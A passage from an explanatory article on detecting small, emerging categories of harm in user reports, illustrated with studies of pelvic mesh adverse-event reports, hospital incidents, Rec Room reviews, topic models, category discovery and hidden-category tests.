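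A rising count in a known category can therefore be the first sign of a new harm being counted under it. Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026) produced counts of this kind in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*. They used a language model to find four million requests for help posted over five years, and sorted them into nine topics that people had defined beforehand. About 29% of the requests concerned scams and 11% concerned harassment, which was rising. The method cannot add new topics. If posts about chatbot doubles became common, they would probably add to the rise in harassment, and someone would have to read a sample to find out why the count had grown.

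The period an analyst chooses also affects whether a growing harm gets its own category. Suppose 1,000 posts described a harm that first occurred in June 2026. They would make up only 0.17% of the 18-month collection, less than the smallest subcategory, but about 3% of a taxonomy built from June alone, since the collection averages about 32,000 posts a month. A longer period is better for a rare but steady harm because it gathers more reports, which helps the harm reach a minimum group size, as in the calculations for Clio. An analyst can afford to build both taxonomies, since the whole Google study cost about $3,515 in computing.

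### Comparing one product with similar ones

Drug regulators have long used disproportionality analysis to find harms in reports, which does not require the reports to form a cluster. The analyst checks whether a complaint makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about similar products.

In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method could have given an early warning about pelvic mesh, a net that surgeons implanted in women to treat prolapse and incontinence. They used free-text reports to Australia's medical regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. Many women suffered severe chronic pain or erosion of the mesh. The regulator withdrew all pelvic mesh for prolapse in November 2017.

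The researchers collected 14,170 reports about medical devices from 2012 to 2017, of which only 102 were about pelvic mesh, 46 about hernia mesh and 84 about other mesh. A topic model produced a topic for pain, and the researchers counted a report as a pain report if at least 5% of its text belonged to that topic.

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Let $a$ be the number of pain reports about pelvic mesh and $b$ the number of other reports about it. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same counts for the comparison product. Then

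$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

A ratio of 1 means pain is equally common in both sets of reports. The table shows the ratio at four dates, with hernia mesh for comparison. The cumulative counts come from Kelly and colleagues, and the ratios and ordinary 95% confidence intervals are calculated from those counts.

| Up to the end of | Pelvic mesh: pain / other | Hernia mesh: pain / other | Ratio | 95% interval |
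|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 7 / 15 | 1 / 14 | 4.8 | 0.7–35 |
| September 2014 | 9 / 17 | 3 / 21 | 2.8 | 0.8–9.0 |
| December 2014 | 26 / 19 | 4 / 27 | 4.5 | 1.7–11.6 |
| December 2017 | 77 / 25 | 8 / 38 | 4.3 | 2.3–8.2 |

In September 2014, for example, pain accounted for 9 of 26 pelvic mesh reports (35%) and 3 of 24 hernia mesh reports (12.5%), a ratio of about 2.8. Analysts call a ratio a signal when its whole confidence interval lies above 1, because chance alone is then unlikely to explain it.

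This method suits small groups because it leaves the thousands of reports about unrelated devices out of the calculation. Pelvic mesh accounted for only 0.7% of the collection, and a few dozen reports about it were enough. The choice of comparison matters, though. When Kelly and colleagues compared pelvic mesh with all other devices, the date of the signal varied widely with the settings.

They tested the reports every quarter and made the threshold stricter because repeated testing raises the chance of a false signal. They also used two other statistical methods alongside the ratio. All three methods gave a signal for the third quarter of 2014, three years before the withdrawal. The paper's simulations, however, use the fourth quarter as the original date. The table fits the later date better, since the interval for September still includes 1, but one quarter's difference hardly affects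 the argument.

The topic model's errors weakened the signal rather than creating it. Clinicians read the mesh reports without knowing which device they concerned or how the model had classified them. They judged that 70 of the 102 pelvic mesh reports were about pain. The model had classified all 70 as pain reports, plus seven others. For hernia mesh, it identified three of the four pain reports and wrongly added five. With the clinicians' counts, the final ratio would have been 7.9 instead of 4.3. The researchers also simulated 1,000 versions of the data with plausible errors, and every version produced a signal by the end of 2017.

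### What hindsight contributed to the pelvic mesh result

Pain was already a known complication of pelvic mesh. The regulator had reviewed the device in 2008, after a warning from its American counterpart, and concluded that complications were rare. Kelly and colleagues chose a known problem to see how the statistics behaved when there was something to find. Their result is evidence that a complaint had become disproportionately common in the reports, but not that software can discover a complication nobody knows about.

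The analysis also used information that nobody had in 2014. The researchers fitted the topic model to all the reports up to 2017, so later complaints helped form the pain topic. The five most frequent topics in the pelvic mesh reports were "mesh", "pelvic", "pain", "bladder" and "erosion". Clinicians set aside "mesh", "pelvic" and "bladder" because these topics mixed possible complications with descriptions of the device or the reasons for using it. The other two were already known complications, and the researchers tested pain, the more frequent one. They also recommended the 5% threshold partly because settings around it gave the earliest signals.

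An analyst searching 100 topics and 50 products for unknown harms would have to test 5,000 combinations. Kelly and colleagues estimated the rate of false signals by randomly dividing all the mesh reports between two made-up products. The proportional reporting ratio gave a false signal in 4.9% of these trials, and the most cautious of the three methods did so in less than 0.5%. If these rates held, the 5,000 tests would produce about 245 false signals with the ratio, or fewer than 25 with the cautious method. Someone would have to investigate each signal, which is feasible with the cautious method but much harder with the ratio.

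A signal also doesn't show why the reports increased. In the last quarter of 2014, 17 of the 19 new reports about pelvic mesh mentioned pain, raising the number of pain reports from 9 to 26. The counts would be the same whether more women were in pain or more of those already in pain decided to report it, perhaps because they had heard about others.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that a systematic check might have supported an earlier withdrawal. This is possible, but software would not necessarily have shortened the three years between the signal and the withdrawal. The regulator had known about complications since before 2013. A ratio might have changed the regulator's view of how serious they were, or it might simply have added to the existing evidence.

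A platform can apply the method to user reports if each one names a product, a feature or an app version. It could check, for instance, whether complaints about private messages are unusually common among reports about one chatbot app. The method is less useful when the same wrong occurs through many products, as it would if every former partner had used a different program.

### Hospital incidents that cut across the categories

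*From free text to clusters of content in health records*, a study of patient incidents in England and Wales, found groups that were missing from a taxonomy but already known. It compares the groups that software formed with the 15 top-level categories that staff had assigned by hand. The software divided a network of similar reports at several levels of detail, from 44 groups down to 3.

Many of the 44 groups were subdivisions of a hand-coded category, such as different kinds of accident. Others, including groups about the labour ward, chemotherapy and radiotherapy, combined reports that staff had filed under various categories. Pressure ulcers, blood transfusions and child protection also had separate groups, though none of them is a top-level category.

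Hospitals already know that patients get pressure ulcers. The classification also has a second level with about 100 categories, and the researchers had not yet checked whether their groups matched any of these, so the groups may be missing only from the shorter first-level list.

Some of these groups are not kinds of harm. The labour ward group contains incidents that happened in one part of the hospital, and its reports resemble one another because they share a specialised vocabulary. That vocabulary was so distinctive that the group remained separate even when the software divided all the reports into only three groups. Such a group is useful to the ward's manager, but reports of a new kind of error on the ward could easily end up in it unnoticed. If a faulty monitor began to give wrong readings during births, the reports would contain words for labour and delivery, so they would join this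 group. Reports of a similar fault in another department would go into a different group, and nobody would see the connection.

"Infection control" was already one of the 15 hand-coded categories, but the software also formed a group about infection control from reports that staff had filed under many different categories. Clustering can thus gather reports of a known harm that were scattered across a taxonomy. This can show that the harm is more common than the official figures indicate, though it doesn't reveal a new one.

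### Harassment in reviews of a virtual-reality game

Singh and O’Hagan (2024), in *Exploring Topic Modelling of User Reviews as a Monitoring Mechanism*, looked for emerging problems in Rec Room, an online platform where people meet and play games, often in virtual reality. They collected about 40,000 reviews from the Steam shop. Steam reviews are a reasonable substitute for user reports because many players describe harassment in them, although the reviewers are addressing other customers.

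The researchers kept the roughly 17,000 reviews of between 6 and 50 words and used a language model to pick out the 3,920 that were negative. BERTopic, the clustering program described earlier, formed 25 clusters from these. Singh and O'Hagan set aside the irrelevant ones and merged the rest by hand into eight themes:

| Theme | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Racism | 207 |
| Problematic child users | 205 |
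| A toxic community | 162 |
| Banned users | 98 |
| Bullying | 66 |
| Harassment of LGBTQ+ people | 32 |
| A faulty reporting system | 19 |
| Technical issues | 14 |

Earlier researchers had already described all eight themes. This makes the study a useful check on the method, because one that missed racism in these reviews would be unlikely to find anything subtler. It is also encouraging that the method found themes as small as 14 reviews, only 0.4% of the negative ones. But Singh and O'Hagan knew from earlier work what kinds of harassment to expect, and they decided which clusters to merge and what to call them. They tracked the average mood of the reviews from year to year but not the individual themes, so the study doesn't show whether any kind of harassment became more frequent.

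The eight themes cover 803 reviews, about a fifth of the negative ones. Anything unfamiliar would more likely have been among the remaining 3,117, or among the reviews the researchers had already removed. They dropped the longest 6% because long texts often deal with several subjects and are harder to cluster, but those reviews also have the most room for a detailed account of something unusual. Selecting only negative reviews carries a similar risk, because a review could count as "positive" if a parent praised the game at length and then mentioned that an adult had followed her child around.

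One known harm, the harassment of children, became harder to see in the clusters. O'Hagan and other colleagues had earlier read 1,000 Rec Room reviews by hand and found accounts of children being harassed. In the clusters, children appeared mainly as harassers, with keywords such as "annoying children" and "toxic children". Singh and O'Hagan do not explain the difference, but a plausible cause is that reviews about child victims were absorbed into clusters about child harassers. A review about a child who insults adults uses many of the same words as one about an adult who insults a child, and there may have been far more reviews about children insulting adults. A cluster named "problematic child users" would then include reviews about children who needed help.

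## Ways to keep small groups, and how to test whether they were kept

The Rec Room reviews about harassed children might have formed their own group if the researchers had asked for smaller clusters, read the reviews that did not fit any cluster, or searched for words that victims use. Most of these methods protect a small group at only one or two of the five stages, and nearly all give people more to read.

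### More clusters, merged by people

K-means is more likely to isolate a small group when it makes many clusters, so the analyst can ask for far more clusters than she wants to present, then merge the ones that describe the same thing. If she divides the invented pool of 10,000 reports into 500 clusters, they average 20 reports each, close to the size of the chatbot group. Reading 500 descriptions at one minute each takes a little over eight hours.

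Merging clusters takes more care than reading them. The 500 clusters form 124,750 pairs, so the analyst needs software to suggest which pairs to compare. If it suggests clusters whose centres are close together, it may never pair two halves of the chatbot group that use different words. People can also merge too much, like the researcher who put criticism and praise of feminism under one heading. Keeping the original clusters visible beneath each merged heading takes almost no work and lets someone else undo a bad merge.

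### Clustering by language, region or user group

If all fourteen chatbot reports were among 500 written in one language, clustering those 500 separately would raise their share from 0.14% to 2.8%. But if they came from ten languages, splitting the pool by language would leave only one or two in each part, too few for any algorithm to find as a group.

Small pools also make chance patterns more likely. In *Semantic Scan*, Maurya, Dyer and colleagues (2016) searched emergency-department notes for disease outbreaks. Because of this risk, they learned topics from all areas together instead of fitting a separate topic model for each area. They used location only afterwards, to check whether any area had more cases of a topic than usual.

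An analyst of user reports could do the same by clustering the whole pool with a multilingual embedding model, then checking whether any cluster comes mostly from one region or age group. This keeps a scattered group together, but it cannot recover a group that the first clustering has already merged into a larger one. Running the software both ways takes little computing but doubles the number of descriptions to read.

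### Reading the noise first

Someone looking for new harms could read HDBSCAN's noise first, instead of discarding it or moving it into the nearest clusters. In the earlier example, the noise contained all fourteen chatbot reports and about 4,000 others. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one chatbot report, she would need to read about 770 reports chosen at random from the noise, or about 1,930 from the whole pool of 10,000.

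Searching the reports that HDBSCAN labels as noise saves effort only if the small group is among them. If HDBSCAN had put eleven of the group's reports in their own cluster and three in the cluster about quarrels, none would be in the noise. The noise also includes reports that are just garbled or very short, which makes it tiring to read.

### Ranking by growth or severity

Dashboards often list the largest groups first. Ranking them by growth can put a small group at the top. Maurya and colleagues compare the number of recent cases in a group, $C$, with the number expected from the previous 30 days, $B$. The score is

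$$F = C \log\frac{C}{B} + B - C \quad \text{if } C > B, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the platform expected two reports about chatbot doubles this month and received 14, while it expected 850 reports about quarrels and received 900. The chatbot group scores 15.2 and the quarrel group scores 1.4. The quarrel group would need about 1,016 reports to match the chatbot group's score, so the score gives more weight to a large relative increase but still takes size into account.

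*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) applied a later version of this method to more than 28 million emergency visits in New York City. One of the top-ranked clusters was a group of nine patients who had drunk tainted coffee, which a minimum group size of ten would have hidden. But the cluster stood out because the software compares arrivals within windows of one to three hours, and reports about a new kind of harm will rarely come in so close together.

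Measuring growth does not help find a steady harm. If fourteen women each month reported chatbot doubles, the expected number would also be fourteen, so the growth score would be zero. The harassment Carmita Wood suffered was also a steady harm.

Ranking by severity would catch some steady harms, such as the rare but dangerous events in the operating-room reports. The analyst could ask a language model to rate each report from 1 to 10. She should rank the individual reports before grouping them, because a group's average can hide a severe minority. If the 900 quarrels each scored 2 and the fourteen chatbot reports each scored 8, a cluster containing all of them would average 2.1. The main weakness is that a model can rate only what the writer describes, so the woman who asked the platform to close her account for "personal" reasons would get a low score.

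### Topic models guided by a word list

Ebrahimi and Peltonen's constrained factorization method reserves some topics for a minority subject. The analyst supplies one list of seed words, such as mental health terms, and chooses how many topics to reserve. She doesn't have to say which words belong together or how common the subject is.

Like ordinary NMF, the method approximates the table of words $X$ by the product of $W$ (topics in each text) and $H$ (words in each topic). It minimizes a different measure of error, the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence:

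$$D(X \,\|\, WH) = \sum_{d}\sum_{w}\left(X_{dw}\log\frac{X_{dw}}{(WH)_{dw}} - X_{dw} + (WH)_{dw}\right)$$

Two constraints apply to every reserved topic $k$. If text $d$ contains no seed words, the topic's weight in that text has an upper limit:

$$W_{dk} \le W_{\max}$$

Seed words must also make up at least a minimum share of the topic. If $S$ is the set of seed words, then

$$\frac{\sum_{w \in S} H_{kw}}{\sum_{w} H_{kw}} \ge \theta_{\min}$$

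During fitting, the software adds a penalty for each broken constraint and increases it while the constraint stays broken. Texts with seed words don't have to belong to a reserved topic, and the other topics may also use seed words.

Ebrahimi and Peltonen tested the method on 500 Finnish YouTube comments, which averaged ten words. Each comment had a 10% chance of receiving four extra words from one of 18 mental-health subjects, so about 50 comments would have received them, or fewer than three per subject. Each subject made up about 0.6% of the collection, roughly four times the share of the chatbot reports in their pool.

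The researchers asked for 20 topics and reserved seven of them. They compared the results with those of eleven other models, including BERTopic, Top2Vec, LDA and ordinary NMF, and gave some of these models, including BERTopic, the same seed words. The constrained method scored highest on both purity and normalized mutual information. Purity here measured how far the topics containing altered comments consisted of comments on a single mental-health subject, while normalized mutual information measures the overall agreement between the topics and the true labels. When the researchers raised the number of topics to 80 and reserved 20 of them, the constrained method's scores rose while those of most other models fell.

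The advantage was smaller when the researchers compared the word probabilities of each inserted subject with those of the closest topic each model learned. The constrained method, a seed-guided model called KeyATM, and ordinary NMF did about equally well, although ordinary NMF had no seed words. The guidance therefore seems to have helped more with sorting the comments than with learning the subjects' vocabulary. The test also favoured any method that relies on words, since four added words are a strong signal in such a short comment.

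The researchers then applied the method to about 5.6 million comments on videos by 20 Finnish YouTubers. Nobody had labelled these comments, so there are no accuracy figures. One reserved topic had "expectation", "Christmas" and "mental health problem" among its main words, and the paper says it shows that mental health problems may worsen around holidays. But according to the appendix, the comments that best matched this topic included some about looking forward to Christmas and others comparing expectations with reality. The minimum share of seed words was 40%, so a reserved topic will look relevant from its word list even when many of its comments are about something else. An analyst should read the texts before naming such a topic.

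The method's main limit for finding new harms is that someone must already suspect the subject to write the list of seed words. The researchers got their best results with $W_{\max}$ at one billionth, which in effect keeps any text without a seed word out of the reserved topics. If the list contained "chatbot" and "clone", a woman's report that her ex "talks to a program that answers like I would" would probably be left out.

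A broad list of words might partly avoid this. An analyst could select the reports that contain words for distress, such as "humiliated", "ashamed" and "scared", and let the method divide them into groups. She would then need to assume only that people who suffer a new harm will say how they feel.

### Category discovery

A platform usually has many reports with known labels. Category-discovery methods learn from these, then sort unlabelled reports that may belong to known or new categories.

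*GLEAN* (Zou, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds answers from a language model to this process. A small model first computes embeddings, and k-means groups them. The software then picks out the texts whose cluster is most uncertain and asks the language model which of several other texts each one most resembles. The language model also names and describes every cluster from the ten or so texts nearest its centre, and chooses the best description for each uncertain text. Further training moves the embeddings closer to the chosen texts and descriptions, and k-means runs again.

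The table shows accuracy on a collection of questions from bank customers, with a quarter of the categories known in advance. The largest third of the categories had 134 to 168 training examples each, and the smallest third had 32 to 104.

| Categories | Before this training | After 20 rounds | After 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest third | 56.2% | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| Smallest third | 55.6% | 78.0% | 73.3% |
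| Known | 67.5% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| New | 47.5% | 72.6% | 74.6% |

The small categories did nearly as well as the large ones, and after 20 rounds they did better. The language model's answers, to which Zou and colleagues attribute the improvement, explain only part of it. Removing either kind of answer lowered accuracy on this collection by four to five percentage points, so the rest of the training must also have contributed much of the rise.

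These results are encouraging for moderately rare categories, but even the smallest category had more than twice as many examples as there are chatbot reports. The method also assumes that the analyst knows the total number of categories, including the new ones. When only 5% of the banking categories were known, accuracy was 31%. The software never sends the language model a text that it has put in the wrong group with high confidence. Each run costs less than a dollar.

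*Towards Real-world Scenario* (2024) also deals with text and makes category sizes deliberately uneven. It reports accuracy on the smallest categories 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points above the best earlier method on three collections. This shows that methods designed for uneven sizes can help, though the gain is modest.

Harder tests with very uneven categories mostly use images. Zhao and Han (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under the Long-Tailed Distribution*, reached 56–83% accuracy on known categories of images but only 28–35% on new ones. For one collection, accuracy on new categories was 78% on a balanced version and 35% on the uneven version. The uneven version also had less than a quarter as many images, so unevenness may not be the only cause of the drop. The four collections in *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) also contain only images. These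 results can't give an error rate for user reports, but they suggest that a method that works on balanced categories may not find rare ones.

Zhao and Han also had their software estimate the number of categories. It estimated 586 for a collection of plant images that had 683, and 6,151 for a larger collection of natural images that had 8,142. The estimates fell further as the researchers made the category sizes more uneven, which they attribute to the software missing the smallest clusters. An analyst who relies on an automatic count could therefore start with too few clusters for the rare harms.

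### Reading a random sample

A person who reads reports at random doesn't depend on embeddings, word lists or summaries. If a kind of harm has prevalence $p$, the number of reports $n$ she must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example is

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

At 0.02%, she must read about 15,000 reports. One example may look like an oddity, so the table also gives the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing three. The hours are based on fifteen seconds per report.

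| Prevalence | Reports for one example | Hours | Reports for three examples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.3 | 630 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 12.5 | 6,300 | 26 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 62.5 | 31,500 | 131 |

Sixty-two hours is about a week and a half of full-time work, which a large platform can easily staff. Noticing that reports are related is harder. A reader who sees one chatbot report on Monday and the next on Thursday of the following week has to remember the first. If five people share the work, the examples will probably go to different readers, so all five would need to write down every report that seemed odd and compare notes.

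Random reading can also test whether the software absorbed unusual reports into larger clusters, which may be worth more than the harms it finds directly. For each unusual report, the analyst can look up what the software did with it. If readers pick out 40 unusual complaints and 30 of them are in clusters whose descriptions don't mention them, she has direct evidence of absorption in her own pool, including for complaints that nobody had named beforehand.

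### Hiding a known category

None of these remedies comes with a figure for how often it preserves a small group on a particular platform. An organisation can estimate this by hiding a category it already knows and checking whether its software and staff rediscover it.

An analyst could use Bluesky's 3,170 reports of doxxing to test whether small groups are kept. She first removes doxxing from the harm taxonomy, the classifier's training data and all language model prompts. She then takes a random sample of the doxxing reports, removes their labels and mixes them with other uncategorized reports. In a pool of 100,000 reports, 1,000 doxxing reports would give a prevalence of 1%, 100 would give 0.1% and 20 would give 0.02%. She runs the hidden reports through the classifier like any new report, because it may classify some of them as harassment. She then runs the rest of the process as usual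 and records the result at each stage.

| Stage | A run passes if |
|---|---|
| Pooled | At least half of the hidden reports reach the residual pool |
| Grouped | One cluster captures at least half of those reports, and they make up at least half of that cluster |
| Shown | The cluster passes the minimum group size |
| Stated | The description says that someone published private details |
| Recognised | A reader who doesn't know what was hidden calls it a distinct wrong that the taxonomy lacks |

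Suppose that 90% of runs pass the pooling stage, 50% of those pass grouping, 70% of those have an adequate description, and readers recognise the wrong in 60% of the remainder. The platform has no minimum group size in this example, so nothing is lost at the display stage. The overall survival rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.19$$

With these invented rates, perfect grouping would double the survival rate to 38%, while perfect pooling would raise it only to 21%. Real rates would show where to spend money.

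The analyst needs many runs for a useful estimate. If the hidden category survived in 4 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 44%. With 19 of 100, it would be about 12% to 28%. The runs should also cover several hidden categories, because 100 runs with doxxing show only how well the platform finds doxxing. Computers can easily repeat the early stages, but each reader can take part only once per category, because someone who has recognised doxxing when it made up 1% of reports will be looking for it when it makes up 0.02%.

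The pool may already contain unlabelled doxxing reports, particularly among the older ones that Bluesky's staff could not categorize. These would raise the true prevalence and make the test easier than intended. Searching for them beforehand, by asking a language model whether each report describes doxxing, would reduce the problem.

A more serious weakness is that a known category already has a vocabulary. Many people who report doxxing use that word, and language models have been trained on thousands of texts about it. The available reports are also ones that somebody managed to label, so they are probably clearer than average. The test is therefore likely to overestimate how well a small group of reports about an unnamed harm would survive. Deleting "doxxing" from the texts would help a little, though phrases such as "posted my address" would remain. It would be better to test with reports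 from before a platform had a category for the harm.

A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a pipeline misses doxxing when it makes up 0.1% of reports, it will probably also miss an equally rare harm that has no name yet, but it may still miss the unnamed harm even if it finds doxxing.

### Tests with emergency-department notes and restaurant reviews

Maurya and colleagues ran a test much like this one, with diseases in place of harms. They had about 340,000 records from ten hospitals in Pennsylvania. Each included a nurse's short note about the patient's complaint, such as "cough/nausea", and a standard diagnosis code. They chose one of the ten most frequent codes, removed every note with that code, and then put some back as if a new disease had broken out. An anthrax attack simulator determined when and where the patients appeared. They created ten outbreaks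 for each code, or 100 in all. The software never saw the codes.

Their method learns 25 background topics from older notes and keeps them fixed. It then learns another 25 from the latest three days of notes and refits these alongside the fixed ones, so the new topics tend to describe whatever the old ones explain poorly. Splitting familiar complaints more finely therefore helps less than it does in an ordinary topic model, which should leave more room for a small new subject. The software assigns each note to one topic and uses the growth score to look for areas with unusually many cases.

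At a setting that allowed one false alarm a month, the method detected 92% of the outbreaks, after an average of five days. Three other topic models detected 77–81%. In one simulated outbreak, the main words of the new topics included "vaginal", "bleeding", "discharge" and "infection". All of these words also occurred in older notes, but not in this combination.

The researchers repeated the test with reviews of restaurants in Las Vegas. They removed one type of restaurant at a time, then added its reviews back in growing numbers, about 20 on the first day and 40 on the second. The method detected 97% of these events, compared with 80–85% for the other methods, and took 2.4 days on average. By then, between 60 and 120 of the removed reviews had been added back.

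These good results show that the test is practical. But the hidden groups grew quickly and were concentrated in one area, which is the pattern the method is designed to detect. A kind of harm that stays at 0.02% of reports and is spread across all areas would be much harder to detect. The ten diagnosis codes were also the most common, so their vocabulary was probably well established.

The test also covered only some of the five stages. The researchers measured how closely the detected topic matched the hidden notes in its words, places and documents, but no language model summarized the groups and no reader had to recognise them. A companion study, *Spatial Semantic Scan* (2015), also built artificial outbreaks from diagnosis codes withheld from the software. The GLEAN experiments withhold categories too, but they test only grouping. There appears to be no published test of this kind that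 uses a platform's own reports and follows them through to a reader.

### False alarms

Smaller clusters also produce more meaningless groups. At its finest setting, Zhao and Han's software counted 146 categories in an image collection that had 100, and 761 in the plant collection, which had 683. At its coarsest setting, it counted 65 and 511. The 146 groups may not include all 100 real categories, because the software may have split some and missed others.

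Suppose an analyst divides a pool into 200 clusters, two of which describe a new harm. If she recognises 80% of the clusters that describe a new harm and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, she flags on average 1.6 real harms and about four false ones. If she divides the pool into 2,000 clusters, five may describe a new harm. She then flags on average four real harms and about 40 false ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is right. This may be acceptable if a flag only leads her to read twenty more reports, which takes five minutes. Changing a policy or accusing a company requires much stronger evidence.

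The hidden-category test can measure false alarms if the analyst includes runs with no hidden reports. Any "new harm" that readers announce in these runs is either a false alarm or a real harm that nobody knew about, and someone would have to investigate each one to tell which.

In a study of real text by Nobles and colleagues, staff at New York City's health department judged the 500 highest-ranked clusters that a topic-based method found in six years of data, along with 500 from a method that looks for unusual individual words. The staff did not know which method had produced each cluster. They considered 320 of the topic-based clusters meaningful, compared with 246 of the others. Of the top 200 topic-based clusters, 26 were highly relevant to public health, and another 102 were meaningful but of little use to the department, including 28 about car accidents. The remaining 72 were meaningless,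 and many such clusters came from misspellings or common words. Five hundred clusters in six years is fewer than two a week, so even this many false alarms took little time to read.

The researchers then let the staff mark which clusters to monitor and which to ignore, and updated the model every two weeks. Over nine months, the updated model found 49 highly relevant clusters, while a version without feedback found 32. The number of clusters similar to ones the staff had already rejected fell from 78 to 3.

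This feedback could also bring absorption back. The updated model keeps the ignored topics but no longer searches them for unusual growth. If a moderator marked quarrels between former partners as a topic to ignore, and the model then assigned reports about chatbot doubles to that topic, those reports could increase for months without raising an alarm. The moderator would have some chance of noticing the change by reading a few random reports from each ignored topic every month.
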